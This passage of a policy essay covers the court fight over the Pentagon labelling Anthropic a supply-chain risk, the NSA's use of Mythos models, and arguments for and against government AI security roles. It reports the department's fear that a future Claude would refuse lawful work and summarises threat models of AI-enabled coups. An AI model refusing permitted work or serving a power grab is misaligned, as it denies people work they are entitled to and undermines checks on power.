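The court's September ruling accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic trains limits into each new version of Claude, and the department can't keep using an old version forever. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse work the department considered lawful and necessary. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In its view, Hegseth excluded Anthropic because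 the company refused an essential contract term, not because it supports AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate, deceptive interference, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". But Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, the Secretary could threaten to apply the same label to any supplier that refused his terms.

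Her concern is serious because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reading, the label therefore depends more on the Secretary's judgement than on anything unusual about a supplier. The majority answers that Congress gave him that judgement, and that courts are badly placed to replace it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The models that would replace Claude are just as opaque.

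The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on department work. It does not bar the rest of the government from using Anthropic's products, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since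 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court does not appear to have ruled on Anthropic's request by early December.

The two sides have not moved closer in public. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic forbids using its software to manage battles or develop weapons. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two bans Lin described in her order.

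### The NSA and Mythos 5

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA, which is part of the Department of War, was using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, even after the designation. Lin treated such cooperation as a sign that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its products. A more charitable explanation is that an agency may accept a risk in a supervised test that it would not accept in a weapon system.

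In June, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, because of the Commerce Department's order on foreign nationals, not the supply-chain designation. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that some analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose access, though the agency may still have been able to use earlier versions.

The NSA had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in the government's own networks. Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had told him that the model broke into almost all of its classified systems within hours. An unnamed official later told a journalist at The Economist that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorised security test. The same official said the NSA's test teams had also lost access to Mythos under the order, which was meant to keep a hacking tool from foreign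 militaries. Nobody has said publicly when the NSA's access returned.

### A protector that is also a customer

Before the dispute, the department's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. The company's contract terms already included its bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Passing the security review did not protect Anthropic when its relations with the department's leaders broke down.

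The partnerships that NSPM-11 promises would give the department much more sensitive information. A company that accepts a mock attack shows the testers how to get into its systems, and a company that asks for help with vetting may reveal which employees it doubts. Nothing public suggests that officials have used this kind of information against Anthropic, but Michael's memo cited private negotiations and a remark to a contractor as evidence of risk. Since the appeals court doesn't require a bad motive, a company might also worry that admitting to weak security would help the department designate it.

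The White House's rule on ending contracts with companies that repeatedly act against NSPM-11 adds to the pressure. The rule also covers subcontracts, and an agency head who makes an exception to keep sharing threat intelligence with such a company must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

The rule's aim is understandable, because soldiers need to know that a supplier can't switch off their equipment. But the same department both offers protection and enforces the rule, so a company may share less than it should, or may keep the help by accepting contract terms it would otherwise refuse.

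Congress could reduce this problem by keeping security help separate from purchasing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 set a precedent by barring the government from using companies' shared threat data to regulate their lawful activities. A similar law could keep the results of security tests from the officials who award contracts. The government could also provide more of the help through a civilian agency, though that agency would still depend on the NSA for much of the intelligence. Neither change would stop a president determined to punish a company.

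The dispute has not ended cooperation between Anthropic and the government. Anthropic continued to discuss Mythos with several agencies while it was suing the government, and it was among the companies that met the president's AI task force in December. A smaller developer without a product that the government badly wants might be less able to disagree.

Several organisations that favour government help with security also supported Anthropic in court. The Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation joined a brief on the company's side. Former heads of the military services and retired senior officers filed another.

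### The case for government involvement

The main economic argument, which the Institute for Progress makes, is that developers will spend too little on security because a theft also harms other people. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $5 billion and everyone else $50 billion, and a $1 billion security measure would make the theft 10 percentage points less likely. On average, the measure would save the developer $0.5 billion, which is less than it costs, but it would save society as a whole $5.5 billion. A government can get the measure adopted by paying for it or requiring it.

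Competition widens the gap, because a company that slows its research to protect itself may lose customers to one that doesn't. Will DePue's remark that AI leaders can't give up speed for security reflects this pressure.

Markets give companies some reason to protect their models. Anthropic's shareholders would lose money if a thief copied its best model, and the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rules required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four working days of judging it material. But investors can't easily see how well a company protects its weights, and a company can't disclose a theft it hasn't noticed.

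Supporters such as Brianna Rosen and Gekker and colleagues also want governments to share what they know about state attackers with companies. AI companies have asked for this too. In March 2025 Anthropic urged the White House to set up classified channels between AI developers and the intelligence agencies and to speed up security clearances for the companies' staff. Few critics object to sharing intelligence in principle. They worry more about what the government might ask for in return.

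### The case against, or for limits

**Concentration of power.** In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought warn that advanced AI could help a few people seize control of a country. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do their work, a head of state who controlled those systems would need far fewer people. Bringing the best models under one government project could make a coup easier.

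Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned OpenAI's board about espionage before the company fired him, argues the opposite. He thinks leaving such power with a company's chief executive is more dangerous, because a chief executive faces fewer checks than a president does. Courts, Congress and a military chain of command at least have long practice in restraining people. The Anthropic case gives some support to both views. The president and his Secretary of War quickly acted against Anthropic after it refused them. A judge then ruled against them, although another court allowed part of what they had done.

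Better security at a data centre doesn't by itself give a government control over the models inside. The danger of government control grows when officials also decide who may work there, which models a company may release and what the models may refuse to do.

Outsiders can't judge government help that is kept secret, which is one reason the Federation of American Scientists wants independent checks on the NSA's assessments of models. The usual argument for secrecy, that publishing the details would help attackers, justifies hiding particular defences but not who checks the agencies' own security.

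Critics of military AI may see a security partnership with the government as a first step towards military work. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, with Meredith Whittaker of Signal, argued in 2024 that commercial AI models are too unreliable and too easy to attack for military targeting and surveillance. Employees may share the concern about partnerships. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company let the contract expire. However, a company could accept help protecting its models from theft without taking on weapons work.

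The separation is harder with the NSA because the agency breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones. If its testers found an unknown flaw in software that an AI company uses, the government would have to choose between getting the flaw fixed and keeping it secret for its own hacking. Officials already have a formal process for such choices, and they sometimes choose secrecy. A partnership agreement could require the NSA to tell the company about every flaw its testers find.

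**Foreign talent and openness.** The Quincy Institute's warning about driving researchers abroad applies to any broad government restrictions. Research also moves faster when people can discuss it freely, and a security agency has more reason to restrict discussion than to encourage it. Both problems would be much smaller if the rules covered only the few employees who can copy the weights.

The government has had its own secrets stolen. In 2017, after criminals and states had used hacking tools stolen from the NSA, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss to the theft of cruise missiles from the military. Such losses are a good argument against giving the government copies of models it doesn't need, but not against government advice, warnings or tests on the developer's own computers.

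**Provoking rivals.** *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns the United States against racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in a single national project. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that China would probably learn of such a project and fear permanent domination. It might respond by spying, then by hacking to sabotage the project, and finally by attacking the data centres. They call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it could discourage either country from trying to gain control.

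Strong security could undermine the standoff, which works only if each side can see what the other is building and interfere with it. A data centre that meets RAND's SL5 should prevent both. A rival that could no longer watch or hack the site might become more nervous, or turn to physical attack. But leaving weights easy to steal would be a poor way to reassure China, because thieves with no interest in stability could take them too. The United States could instead protect the weights fully and tell rivals more about the size and purpose of its largest projects.

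Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted in 2025 that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack that everyone can recognise. With AI, a country would have to strike first, on uncertain evidence of its rival's progress, and could start a war by mistake.

### From advice to a state-run project

Advice, such as the NSA guidance that Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly proposed, requires the least from the government and AI companies. Critics such as Anne Neuberger, a former NSA official, think companies should have to do much more.

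Voluntary government help gives developers more people and intelligence, and President Trump chose this approach in NSPM-11. Its weakness is that developers can decline, as the Congressional Research Service noted of the related scheme for early access to models. The Anthropic dispute gives companies a new reason to decline, though they would also lose the government's warnings.

Binding standards would apply even to developers that prefer not to cooperate. Arnold supports government audits, while Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's purchasing chief, has objected to the cost of outside checks on military suppliers. If Congress wrote the standards and courts could review them, a company in a dispute like Anthropic's would know in advance what it had to do, and officials would have less freedom to reward friends and punish critics.

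A state-run project would involve the government most. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to develop AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are among the critics of this idea. The Institute for Progress' plan for government-owned data centres would involve the government less.

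Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is the best-known forecast of such a project. He predicted the US government would have one in some form by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence". He expected the companies to join more or less voluntarily, perhaps through contracts like those of aircraft makers, rather than be seized by soldiers. He also thought their core researchers would move to a secure site. Security was one of his main reasons, since he believed only the government could stop China from stealing the results.

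By late 2026, some of this had happened. Developers were submitting models for government review, the NSA was deciding which models count as dangerous, and Trump had created a Super Intelligence Force. But the companies still owned their models, competed with one another and set their own research goals. No public programme had merged their work or moved their researchers to a government site.

Officials had instead intervened through orders and threats. Within four months, the government threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, banned its products from federal agencies and made it withdraw two models, without owning any of the company. Buying Anthropic would be difficult, since Michael's interviewer on CNBC put its value at the time of the listing at almost $2 trillion, far more than the $1.15 trillion in the House's defence bill for 2027. The dates Aschenbrenner gave have not yet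 passed, and the contracts he described could be signed without a purchase. But companies would have to trust the department that manages them, and Anthropic was still in court against that department in December.
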